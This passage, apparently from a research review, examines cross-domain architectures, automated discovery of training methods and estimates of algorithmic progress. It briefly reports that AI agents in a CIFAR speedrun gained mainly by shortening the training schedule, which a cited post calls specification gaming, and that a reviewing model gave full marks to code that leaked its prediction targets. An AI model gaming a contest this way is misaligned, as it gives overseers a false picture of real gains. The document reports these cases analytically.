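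- **Augmentation:** Random rotations teach the network that orientation doesn't matter.
- **Loss:** An extra term scores the distances between nearby atoms.

In *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025) similarly moved rotation symmetry from a transformer's layers into its training objective. Two networks can therefore have nearly identical layers but depend on very different assumptions. SimpleFold shows that a transformer can predict protein structures without triangle updates, but not that it could have learned to do so from experimental structures alone.

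### Weather forecasting

Weather models must account for the shape of the Earth. On a regular grid of latitude and longitude, cells shrink towards the poles, and a cell at 60 degrees north has half the area of one at the equator. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, from 2023, avoids this in its main layers by passing information over a nearly even mesh around the globe. Huawei's Pangu-Weather, from the same year, is a transformer with position terms that depend on latitude and altitude. Both beat the leading physics-based forecasts on most measures.

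Other weather models have used more general layers. Stormer, also from 2023, is close to a standard Vision Transformer and performed competitively, but it has a weather-specific input layer and a loss that gives more weight to conditions near the ground. Microsoft's Aurora combines Perceiver-style input layers with a Swin transformer, so that one model can use datasets with different variables. These systems also differ in resolution, training data and objectives, so comparing their forecast scores can't show how much the built-in geometry matters.

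### Language models are changing too

Variants that need less computation are replacing the standard transformer even in language, where the architecture began. In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many alternative subnetworks, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses this design, so it runs only a tenth of its parameters at a time.

Other changes replace attention. Linear attention stores everything it has read in a matrix S of fixed size. For each new token, with query q, key k and value v written as rows, it computes

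S ← S + kᵀv, output = qS.

If keys and values each have 128 entries, S always contains 16,384 numbers. Ordinary attention stores 256 numbers per token, or 25.6 million after 100,000 tokens. State-space layers work similarly to linear attention but can also change the existing contents of S at each step, for example to let old information fade. *Priming* (2026) treats linear attention as a special case of state-space layers.

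The drawback is that stored items interfere with each other. Suppose one token has key (1, 0) and value 5, and another has key (0.6, 0.8) and value 10. A query of (1, 0) should retrieve 5, but the layer returns 1 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 11. Softmax attention can put nearly all its weight on the first token.

Hybrid models therefore keep some ordinary attention layers. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains that this preserves the ability to find information in long texts while making the model more efficient to run. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Kimi-K3 all use full attention in a minority of their layers and linear or limited-window attention in the rest. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that linear layers also contribute to retrieval by building the query that the attention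 layers use to look up earlier tokens.

These changes are evidence against a single fixed architecture, but not against general methods. Routers and fixed-size summaries contain no rules of grammar, and they save computation on long inputs or large models whatever the data are. Hybrids have already spread to robot control and to the genome model Evo, which uses long convolutions.

### What would count as convergence?

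Widespread use of transformers is weak evidence that they are the best design for every domain. Better evidence would be a network that matches the best specialised model in each domain with only its input and output layers changed. Both models would need the same compute, tuning and training data, and that data could not include examples generated by the specialised model. If Sutton is right, the general network's relative performance should also improve as compute increases.

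None of the models above passes this test. SimpleFold performs worse than AlphaFold 2 and was trained partly on its predictions. PET-OAM-XL nearly matches the best equivariant models but seems to need more compute than some of them. The plain transformer for molecules comes closest to passing, but it matched eSEN only on some measures and in one domain.

Even a network that passed might have done so because it had better tools. Engineers have spent years optimising chips and software for transformers, and other designs can't always use that work. For example, many interatomic potentials calculate forces as the gradient of the energy, so training them on forces requires the gradient of a gradient. *DPA4* notes that software built for language models doesn't handle this directly, and presents an implementation that made training three times faster.

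*Universal Machine-learning Molecular Dynamics at the Speed of Empirical Potentials* (2026) describes a related equivariant model, DPA4C, designed together with its GPU code. Its largest version approaches the accuracy of the established MACE-Omat equivariant models and runs about 100 times faster. Equivariant models may therefore be slow partly because they lack engineering work, as well as because enforcing symmetry takes extra computation.

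Measuring both FLOP and running time helps separate these explanations. If a general network is faster but doesn't use fewer FLOP, better software for the other designs could reverse the result. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments, networks with more built-in symmetry improved faster by either measure. But none of those networks was a standard transformer, so the result doesn't show how much transformers benefit from better tools.

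## Do improvements discovered by machines generalise?

Since about 2017, researchers have automated part of the search for better deep learning methods. A program proposes changes to an architecture, an optimizer or a training script, tests each one briefly and keeps the best. Most changes invented by people brought no clear gain when others retested them. Changes found by machines carry an extra risk of not generalising, because a search repeats the same short test hundreds of times and keeps whatever scores well on it.

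### How automated search works

The search space is the set of possible changes, which may be a short list of depths and widths or any edit to a training script. A quick test scores each candidate, usually by training a small model for a few minutes, because full training runs would take too much compute. Selection keeps the best candidates and builds new ones from them. In the newest systems, a language model writes the changes and reads the results.

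A search can select a change that scored well only by chance. If 100 changes have no effect and each score contains random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 per cent, the best of them will appear to help by about 0.5 per cent. Retesting that change with new random seeds exposes the error.

Rerunning a test with new random seeds doesn't reveal whether a change helps only in the test's own setting. For example, a change that speeds up the first five minutes of training but slows down the rest will look like an improvement in a five-minute test, whatever the seed.

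### The early record

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2017) trained one network to propose designs for others and tested thousands of them on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. A follow-up, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2018), searched for a small building block on CIFAR-10 and stacked more copies of it for ImageNet. The resulting network was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best human design and needed 28 per cent less computation per image. A machine-found design could therefore carry over to a bigger dataset and a bigger model, although both datasets consisted of photographs. Later work found that random search often did about as well as elaborate search methods, which suggests that much of the improvement came from how people had designed the search space.

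*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) started from empty programs and basic mathematical operations, and evolved a small neural network trained by gradient descent. The programs it evolved depended on the conditions they were tested in. With little training data, the search added noise that worked like dropout, and with few training steps it made the learning rate fall over time.

A similar search at Google produced the Lion optimizer, published in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). For gradient g, running average m and parameters θ, each step computes

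u = sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g)
θ ← θ − η(u + λθ)
m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g,

where λ sets the weight decay. Every parameter moves by the same amount η, apart from weight decay, and Lion stores one running average where Adam stores two. To limit overfitting to the cheap test, the researchers checked promising programs on progressively larger tasks. They reported savings of up to five times the compute in pretraining image models.

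Independent tests on language were less favourable to Lion. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) found that its advantage disappeared in BERT and T5 training against a baseline whose learning rate fell to zero. In Wen and colleagues' tests, Lion was also one of the ten optimizers that gave at most a modest speedup over a well-tuned AdamW.

### DiscoRL and AlphaEvolve

The clearest success on unseen tasks comes from reinforcement learning. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the hand-written learning rule with a network that sets targets for an agent's predictions and actions. They trained many agents on 57 Atari games and adjusted the rule by gradient descent to increase the agents' reward.

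The resulting rule, DiscoRL, beat existing methods on Atari and on ProcGen, a set of games that played no part in the discovery. A version discovered on 103 environments did better on other unseen tasks than the version discovered on Atari alone, so using more varied environments seems to make a rule more general. All of these environments were games or simulations, so the results don't show whether the rule would work on a physical robot.

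AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs, searched for a better rule for dividing matrix products into blocks on Google's chips. It used half of a collection of real matrix shapes for the search and was tested on the other half. The new rule made the matrix-multiplication kernels 23 per cent faster on average and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. By Amdahl's law, those figures are consistent with the kernels taking up about 5 per cent of the training time. AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5 per cent faster. As with kernels written by people, these gains depend more on the chip and the matrix shapes than on the kind of data.

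### One search in three domains

*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) tested transfer between domains directly, with 3,106 training runs on molecules written as SMILES, protein sequences and English web text. All of them started from the same transformer, with about 8.6 million parameters, and each lasted five minutes on one GPU. In each search, an agent based on GPT-5.4 ran about 100 experiments, editing the training script and keeping only the changes that lowered the loss.

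There were two comparison searches. In one, the same agent could change only hyperparameters. The other tried random architectures with the default hyperparameters. These are the average best losses, in bits per byte:

| Search | Molecules | Proteins | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default model) | 0.596 | 3.977 | 1.153 |
| Random architectures | 0.591 | 3.971 | 1.130 |
| Agent, hyperparameters only | 0.581 | 3.976 | 1.147 |
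| Agent, any change | 0.586 | 3.967 | 1.123 |
| Improvement from the full search | 1.7% | 0.25% | 2.6% |

On English, tuning hyperparameters lowered the loss by 0.006 and the full search lowered it by 0.030. Wijaya attributes the difference, 81 per cent of the full gain, to architecture. Random architectures, generated without a language model, achieved about three quarters of the full gain. They varied in depth and width, so part of the gain may come from finding a better model size for a five-minute run.

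On molecules, searching over architectures seemed to make results worse, since the agent did better when it could change only hyperparameters. The difference in final loss was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.25), but the hyperparameter-only search reached good results significantly sooner. Both searches had the same number of experiments, so those used on architectures probably left fewer for tuning the learning rate. On proteins, the differences were too small to separate the methods.

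The agent found different architectures in each domain, yet all 41 of its changes transferred to the other domains with a loss less than 1 per cent worse. Wijaya calls them universal, but 1 per cent is a generous threshold when the whole search improved the loss by only 0.25 to 2.6 per cent. On proteins, a change could worsen the loss by four times as much as the whole search improved it and still meet the threshold.

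Swapping whole architectures between domains gives better evidence. On English, the best molecule architecture came within 0.02 per cent of the best English one, so it kept nearly all of the 2.6 per cent gain. The protein architecture was 0.80 per cent worse than the best English one, so it lost nearly a third of the gain. On molecules, however, it was 0.71 per cent better than the molecule architecture. These differences are hard to interpret because five repeats of the same search on molecules gave final losses up to 1.9 per cent apart.

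Some of the changes, such as gated activation functions and sharing keys and values between attention heads, were already common in language models, and the agent's training data probably included them. Their success across domains is therefore partly evidence about how well human inventions generalise.

The five-minute test also predicted only roughly how architectures would rank after longer training. Wijaya trained 20 random architectures on molecules for both five minutes and two hours, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.54. The experiment did not test larger models.

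### Longer training

In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra improve a small language model in nine ways, such as using fewer parameters or less training data. Each candidate program trained the model for up to ten minutes and had to reach a fixed level of quality. Some savings were large. One program reached that level with 13.2 million parameters, compared with 50.3 million in the original model.

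Chen and colleagues then retrained six of the programs for an hour. One of them reached a loss of 0.959 bits per byte after 30 minutes, using 43 per cent fewer tokens than the original program needed for the same loss. It stayed ahead until about minute 51. But after 60 minutes all six were behind the original, with losses of 0.937 to 0.977 compared with its 0.930.

The learning-rate schedule explains at least part of this reversal. In the program with the 43 per cent saving, the learning rate had fallen to its minimum after about 27 minutes, so later training changed the model very little. The schedule probably also exaggerated the early lead, because lowering the learning rate usually brings a quick improvement, which the original program had not yet had.

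The ideas did better than the finished programs. Chen and colleagues gave an agent a library of discoveries from all nine searches and let it search again with one-hour training runs. Its best program reached 0.911 at the same model size as the original. With equal training compute, its training loss was 2.8 per cent lower. But this program came from a new search at the new training length, so it shows that the ideas were useful in that search, not that they transfer unchanged. A one-hour search without the library would show how much the ideas contributed.

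### New seeds and new tasks

Arbor is an agent system that keeps its hypotheses and results in a tree, so that later experiments can build on earlier ones. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated its two model-training results with two new random seeds each. An improved optimizer reached the target loss in 3,237.5 steps on average, compared with 3,325 for a tuned version of Muon. An improved training script lowered the final loss from 1.098 to 1.028. Both results were close to those from the search, so the original gains were not just lucky runs.

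Arbor also improved the software that controls a web-searching agent. On held-out questions from BrowseComp, the benchmark used in the search for improvements, accuracy rose from 45.3 to 67.7 per cent. Without further changes, the same software raised accuracy on two other benchmarks from 25.5 to 31.5 per cent and from 61 to 69 per cent. These gains were about a quarter to a third of the gain on BrowseComp, and the second is uncertain because scores on that benchmark varied by more than six points. Transfer between tasks for an agent's control software may also be weak evidence about training methods.

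Another result shows that a gain can mostly disappear on new tasks. Claude Code, a general coding agent, improved a system for command-line tasks by 16.7 percentage points on the 36 tasks it could practise on, but by only 1.9 points, or one task, on 53 held-out tasks. Arbor's gains were 13.9 points on the practice tasks and 7.5 on the held-out tasks. Its held-out scores may be slightly too high, because it accepted a change only if the change also improved the held-out score.

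### When the test is the problem

*CliffSearch* (Mroueh, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) used language models to invent optimizers and to review them for correctness and originality. Each optimizer trained a small character-level transformer on Shakespeare's plays. Under detailed review instructions, the best accepted invention had a validation loss of 2.87, worse than ordinary Adam's 2.44. Under looser instructions, two searches produced accepted optimizers with losses of about 1.77.

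Even those two successes are weak evidence of better optimizers. All the optimizers used the same training settings, and the baselines did badly with them. AdamW's loss was 4.82, while guessing evenly among the 65 characters in the Shakespeare dataset would give 4.17. A loss worse than guessing is a sign of severe overfitting, so the winners may have succeeded by memorising less rather than training faster. These winners were variants of Muon, while the best optimizers from a separate search on small classification tasks were variants of Adam. The kind of model used in a search may therefore affect which family of optimizers it favours.

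In the same study, a search for new connections between transformer layers produced a reported validation loss of 0.0073. A model with that loss would give the correct next character an average probability of about 99 per cent in text it had never seen, which is not plausible. The published code treats neighbouring characters as if they were parallel copies of one character, which would let the model see the characters it has to predict. The reviewing model gave this code full marks for correctness, and Mroueh and colleagues describe the result as a breakthrough.

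### Recombining and inventing

Most agents so far have combined known techniques. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, ran 1,197 trials on three training tasks and improved results on all three. On one task, a language-model benchmark score rose by 38.7 per cent after the agents switched the model to a faster attention kernel and used the time saved to train on more tokens. That gain depends on the chip and the time limit, and much of it comes from training more in the same time, so it isn't a compute-equivalent gain.

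Improvements discovered by machines are also often tuned to one setting. The blog post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made most of their gains in a contest for fast image-classifier training by shortening the training schedule. Both models did this in every run, cutting the schedule from 10.5 passes over the data to between 9 and 9.75. A change like this has little meaning outside that contest.

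Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents without internet access on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

A more direct test of invention would be to ask an agent to devise a training method as good as a recent human-designed one it had never seen. If the agent already knew that method, it could succeed by recalling it.

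### Seeds, training lengths, model sizes and domains

Saying that an improvement generalises can mean four things, and the evidence differs for each. Transfer to new seeds is the easiest to show, and Arbor's training improvements did transfer to new seeds. None of the six finished programs in Auto-Research Arena transferred to longer training, although their ideas were useful in a new search.

The best recent example of an improvement carrying over to larger models is Muon, which humans invented. It became known through the nanoGPT speedrun, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that the developers of the much larger GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 later used it. AI agents had made four recent contributions to the same speedrun by April 2026, so their discoveries could also reach larger models. However, none of the agent searches described here tested its discoveries by training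 a much larger model, and Lion's history is a reason not to assume that they would work there.

DiscoRL and Wijaya's architecture swaps both support transfer between domains, but the first is limited to games and the second to very small sequence models. A stricter test would be whether a change found on English beats a well-tuned baseline on proteins. Staying within 1 per cent of another model found by search is much easier.

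## How is algorithmic progress measured, and how much of it depends on scale?

Most compute-equivalent gains describe a single method, but researchers have also tried to measure how quickly all improvements together reduce the compute needed for a given result. The best-known estimate for language models is that this compute halves about every eight months. Later experiments suggest that much of this progress came from better data and from two changes that help more as training runs grow. The same methods seem to have brought much smaller gains to small training runs.

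### Tracking a fixed level of performance

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of performance and track the minimum compute needed to reach it over time. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the performance of AlexNet as the benchmark. AlexNet is the 2012 image classifier that set off the current interest in deep learning, and its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 per cent of ImageNet test photographs. By 2019, a network called EfficientNet could match this with 44 times less training compute, which means the compute required had halved every 16 months. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes over the data and half as many operations per pass.

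The 44-fold gain depends on how long AlexNet trained. It reached 78.8 per cent accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have made the gain 30-fold. Tuning also affected the result. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate smoothly instead of in sudden steps, the measured gain of the newer networks often rose two- to fourfold, with no meaningful change in their final accuracy.

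The choice of performance level can matter even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated how long it took for the compute needed to reach a given ImageNet accuracy to halve, this time counting only the model's first guess. The estimate was 7.7 months for 60 per cent accuracy and 0.67 months for 88 per cent. A demanding target makes progress look very fast because an old method may need an enormous amount of compute to reach it, or may never reach it.

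### Fitting a trend over time

The alternative is to fit a formula to many published models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (a different Ho from the one who worked on diffusion models), added the year of publication, Y, to the usual scaling law:

L = (A/N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀)).

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and Y₀ a reference year. The constants a and b measure progress. Each passing year lowers the loss as if the model and its dataset had grown. "Effective" parameters double every (α/a) · ln 2 years, and effective data every (β/b) · ln 2 years. If the doubling times are 24 and 12 months, then over two years effective parameters double and effective data quadruple. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so effective compute grows eightfold, doubling every eight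 months.

Ho and colleagues also found roughly eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, when they fitted their formula to 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a similar formula to image classifiers and got nine months. They think Hernandez and Brown estimated slower progress partly because AlexNet's accuracy is easy to match.

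*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) tracks how many samples, or steps of experience in a game or simulation, algorithms need to reach a fixed level of performance. The number needed halved every 10 to 18 months on Atari games. In simulated control, it halved every 5 to 24 months when the agent received the simulator's exact state, and every 4 to 9 months when it received images.

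| Domain | Source | Quantity that fell | Halving time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Hernandez and Brown | Training compute | 16 months |
| Images | Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute | 9 months (4 to 25) |
| Language | Ho and colleagues | Training compute | 8 months (5 to 14) |
| Games and simulated control | Dorner | Samples | 4 to 24 months, depending on the task |

The last row isn't comparable with the others. An agent can learn more from each sample by using a larger network or by training on the same sample repeatedly, and both take more compute.

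Extrapolating the language trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a total gain of about 22,000 times. Ho and colleagues warned against taking this figure literally, because they observed no gain that large in their data and the extrapolation does not account for the possibility that improvements help large models more than small ones.

### Newer estimates and their error bars

An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, by one of the researchers behind the 2024 language estimate, reviews later estimates. Most of them measure language models by benchmark scores instead of loss. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated in 2025 that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, with an interval of 2 to 40. Another 2025 paper, by Ho and others, estimated a 6-fold yearly fall with its main method, with a range of 2 to 50, and a 20-fold fall with a second method. Scher's overall guess was also 20-fold,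 with an interval of 2 to 200. The essay's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

The intervals are wide partly because developers often don't publish their training compute, and because few benchmarks stay useful for long. With so few models to compare, a single pair can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, the annual gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million times.

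### Selection effects

The formula that Ho and colleagues used also assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms in a given year, a problem that more data would not fix. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this assumption can distort the result.

Two laboratories might reach the same loss in the same year, one with a better algorithm and 10 billion tokens, the other with a worse algorithm and 100 billion. Researchers who fit a model that treats the algorithms as equal would infer that ten times more data makes no difference. They would then attribute later improvements to better algorithms when larger datasets caused them. If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the researchers would instead overestimate the effect of data and underestimate algorithmic progress.

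In Whitfill's simulations, the true rate of progress was 45 per cent a year, but the estimated rate was 93 per cent when algorithm quality and dataset size had a correlation of −0.5, and 16.5 per cent when the correlation was 0.5. Nobody knows which case is closer to reality, though a discrepancy in the exponent for data, β, suggests overestimation. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so a β that is nine times too small makes the estimate nine times too high. Taken literally, correcting for this would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

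Experiments avoid this bias, because the researchers themselves decide which algorithm gets how much compute.

### Two loss curves with different slopes

An experiment at one scale can still mislead if the gain changes with compute. Suppose an old and a new method have the following losses, measured above a floor that no method can beat:

old method: 4 × C^(−0.06)
new method: 4 × C^(−0.09),

where C is training compute in units of 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two methods are equally good at C = 1. Beyond that, the old method needs C^1.5 to match the new one, so the compute-equivalent gain is C^1.5/C = √C.

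| Compute for the new method | Loss above the floor | Compute the old method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.64 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.75 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Suppose everyone has switched to the new method, nobody invents anything else, and laboratories increase their compute about fourfold each year, roughly the historical rate. The gain over the old method then doubles every year. A study that compared each year's models with the old method would report rapid algorithmic progress, even though only compute had changed.

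The measured gain also depends on the reference method. If a third method needs half as much compute as the new one at every scale, its gain over the new method is always 2, but its gain over the old method grows from 28 at C = 100 to 283 at C = 10,000.

### From LSTMs to transformers

Gundlach and colleagues found that in language modeling, the transformer's efficiency advantage over LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading recurrent networks before 2017, grows with scale. Loss above its irreducible minimum fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for transformers, where C is training compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the highest loss they compared, and 29 times as much to reach the lowest. A transformer with 2017 components had an exponent of −0.089, so later design changes hardly affected how quickly loss fell with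 compute.

The second scale-dependent change was the switch from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla scaling law, which gives large models more training data. Here Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the published formulas, assuming that developers had followed each law in turn. They then extended all their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, on a log scale |
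|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including an assumed twofold gain from mixtures of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same set of changes might improve efficiency only about 20-fold.

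The total is extrapolated far beyond the experiments. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. With the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total would be 485 if the difference between the two slopes were 25 per cent smaller, and 35,860 if it were 25 per cent larger. In both cases, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the total. Better tuning might have given the LSTMs a steeper slope, since few researchers have studied how to scale them. However, the experiments may understate the transformer's lead, because the training texts were only 128 tokens long and transformers tend to use long contexts better than recurrent networks do.

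Estimates of the efficiency gain differ even for the transformer alone. Ho and colleagues estimate that it improved on earlier architectures by a factor of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Hernandez and Brown got a factor of 61 by comparing it with a 2014 translation system. Gundlach and colleagues' curves give a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels.

They also give a real example of how measured progress depends on the reference algorithm. A series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing compute would show progress of 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but a constant gain of about a factor of 2, with no annual progress, when measured against ordinary transformers.

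### Small changes tested together

Multiplying the gains of separate improvements also overstates progress. For all the changes from the LSTM to a modern transformer, Gundlach and colleagues predicted a 21.7-fold gain this way but measured a 7.9-fold gain. For the changes made since 2017 alone, they predicted a 3.55-fold gain and measured a 1.33-fold gain. Those changes were a gated activation function, a different normalization, a new learning-rate schedule and rotary position encodings, which mark a token's position by rotating its query and key.

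Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a finished design depend on one another, so removing one exaggerates its contribution. For example, a modern car with a 1910 engine might run worse than the original 1910 car. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, though. When they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the changes since 2017 gave a gain of 2.7, much closer to the prediction.

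Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divided improvements into "compute-dependent" ones, which pay off mainly in large training runs, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at any scale. They tested several on language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters:

| Change | Classification | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
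| Sparse attention (each token attends to only some of the others) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (attention heads share keys and values) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encodings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary encodings and FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse and multi-query attention made the smaller model less compute-efficient and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. A laboratory that tried them only at the smaller size would probably have dropped them. But the combined gain from the supposedly scale-independent changes also varied, falling by almost half at the larger size. Two model sizes and a fixed number of training steps are too little evidence for a trend, but they do show that a gain can shrink with scale as well as grow.

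### Better data and distillation

Some measured progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. The formula used by Ho and colleagues can't show whether a gain came from an algorithm that learns more from each token or from a dataset with better tokens. Beren (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data explain most of the gains, but noted that changes to architectures and optimizers, such as Muon, had recently begun to contribute more.

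In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this by combining public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text datasets from the same years. They scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 to the 2025 dataset gave a gain of 12.0, and the same move in model design gave 3.7.

If those two gains multiplied, making both changes would give a 44-fold gain. Patel and Han measured a combined improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, so the gains overlap, much as the changes to the transformer do. When they describe data and model improvements as mostly independent, they mean that the effects on benchmark scores add up, which is compatible with a combined compute saving of less than 44-fold.

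The advantage of better data may be smaller in large models, which have enough capacity to learn from text of mixed quality. The advantage also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than models trained on an older set of ordinary web pages. Patel and Han think this is probably because the benchmarks contain only general English questions, and that a test of coding or medicine might have reversed the order.

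Distillation can also look like algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute, an apparent efficiency gain of about 33 times. However, DistilBERT needed BERT as its teacher, so training both took 103 per cent of BERT's compute. Distillation therefore saves compute only in reproducing a level of performance that another model has already reached.

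### Splitting up a 600-fold saving

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) divides progress in language models into five kinds: better learning algorithms, techniques that make long inputs practical, optimisations for particular hardware, better data, and changes that have no sensible measure of efficiency. Byrnes estimates that learning algorithms, excluding the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, have improved less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year.

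As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a 600-fold saving. He suggests that this might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from hardware-specific optimisations and 8 from better data. Only the learning algorithms and better data reduce the number of operations, by 40-fold in total or about 1.7-fold a year. This is close to Patel and Han's 1.57-fold and well below the 10-fold in Epoch AI's essay. The agreement is weak support, because Byrnes chose his factors to fit a known total. Both figures also come from small models and leave out most of the recent progress in reinforcement learning.

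Byrnes's last category includes training with human feedback and the ability to process images as well as text. The compute-equivalent gain may not exist for such changes. For example, a model trained only on text can't describe a photograph, however much compute its developers use.

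## Do gains in separate domains add up to general effective compute?

A single number can represent a laboratory's effective compute only if each innovation multiplies compute by about the same factor in every domain. Let C be training compute and g₁(d), g₂(d) and so on the compute-equivalent gains of successive innovations in domain d. If the gains multiply, then

effective compute in domain d = C × g₁(d) × g₂(d) × …

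The total gain in effective compute will be the same in every domain, whichever innovations a laboratory adopts, only if the gain from each one is the same in every domain. Otherwise, progress has to be reported separately for each domain.

Here is an invented example with three innovations:

| Innovation | Code | Other text | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faster kernel | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Better filtering of training text | 3 | 3 | 1 |
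| Training on answers that a program can check | 5 | 1.2 | 1 |
| All three | 30 | 7.2 | 2 |

(The kernel increases the number of operations per hour, so these totals are relative to chip time rather than FLOP.)

The geometric average of the three totals is about 7.6, which is a quarter of the true gain for code and nearly four times the true gain for proteins. The average also depends on the mix of tests. If eight out of ten tests were about code, it would be about 20 for the same models. Real gains can vary even more, as in Davidson and colleagues' estimates for training with human feedback.

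### Progress on different kinds of task

Hardly anyone has measured the same set of innovations in many domains, so most of the evidence comes from trends in what models can do. These trends reflect more compute and better data as well as better methods.

METR tracks a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared trends on nine benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software, mathematics contests and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at similar rates. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

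Similar growth from different starting points is compatible with a general rise in effective compute, so a single number for effective compute fits computer use better than its short horizons suggest. It doesn't fit driving, where horizons grow much more slowly. If software horizons double every four months, they grow 32-fold in the time driving horizons take to double. But Tesla trains its driving system separately and runs it on a chip in the car, so the slow progress could come from its data or hardware rather than from methods that failed to transfer.

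METR warns that each benchmark's result is noisy, partly because many task lengths are estimates. The choice of benchmarks probably also favours tasks on which progress is fast, because benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. The benchmarks mostly don't test the main skills of managers and nurses.

Later results suggest that progress depends on whether a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures of progress since 2023. Progress had sped up on three of them: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. On these three, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement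 learning because answers are easy to check.

Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, did not speed up. Models on this benchmark get only five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on such conditions. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect.

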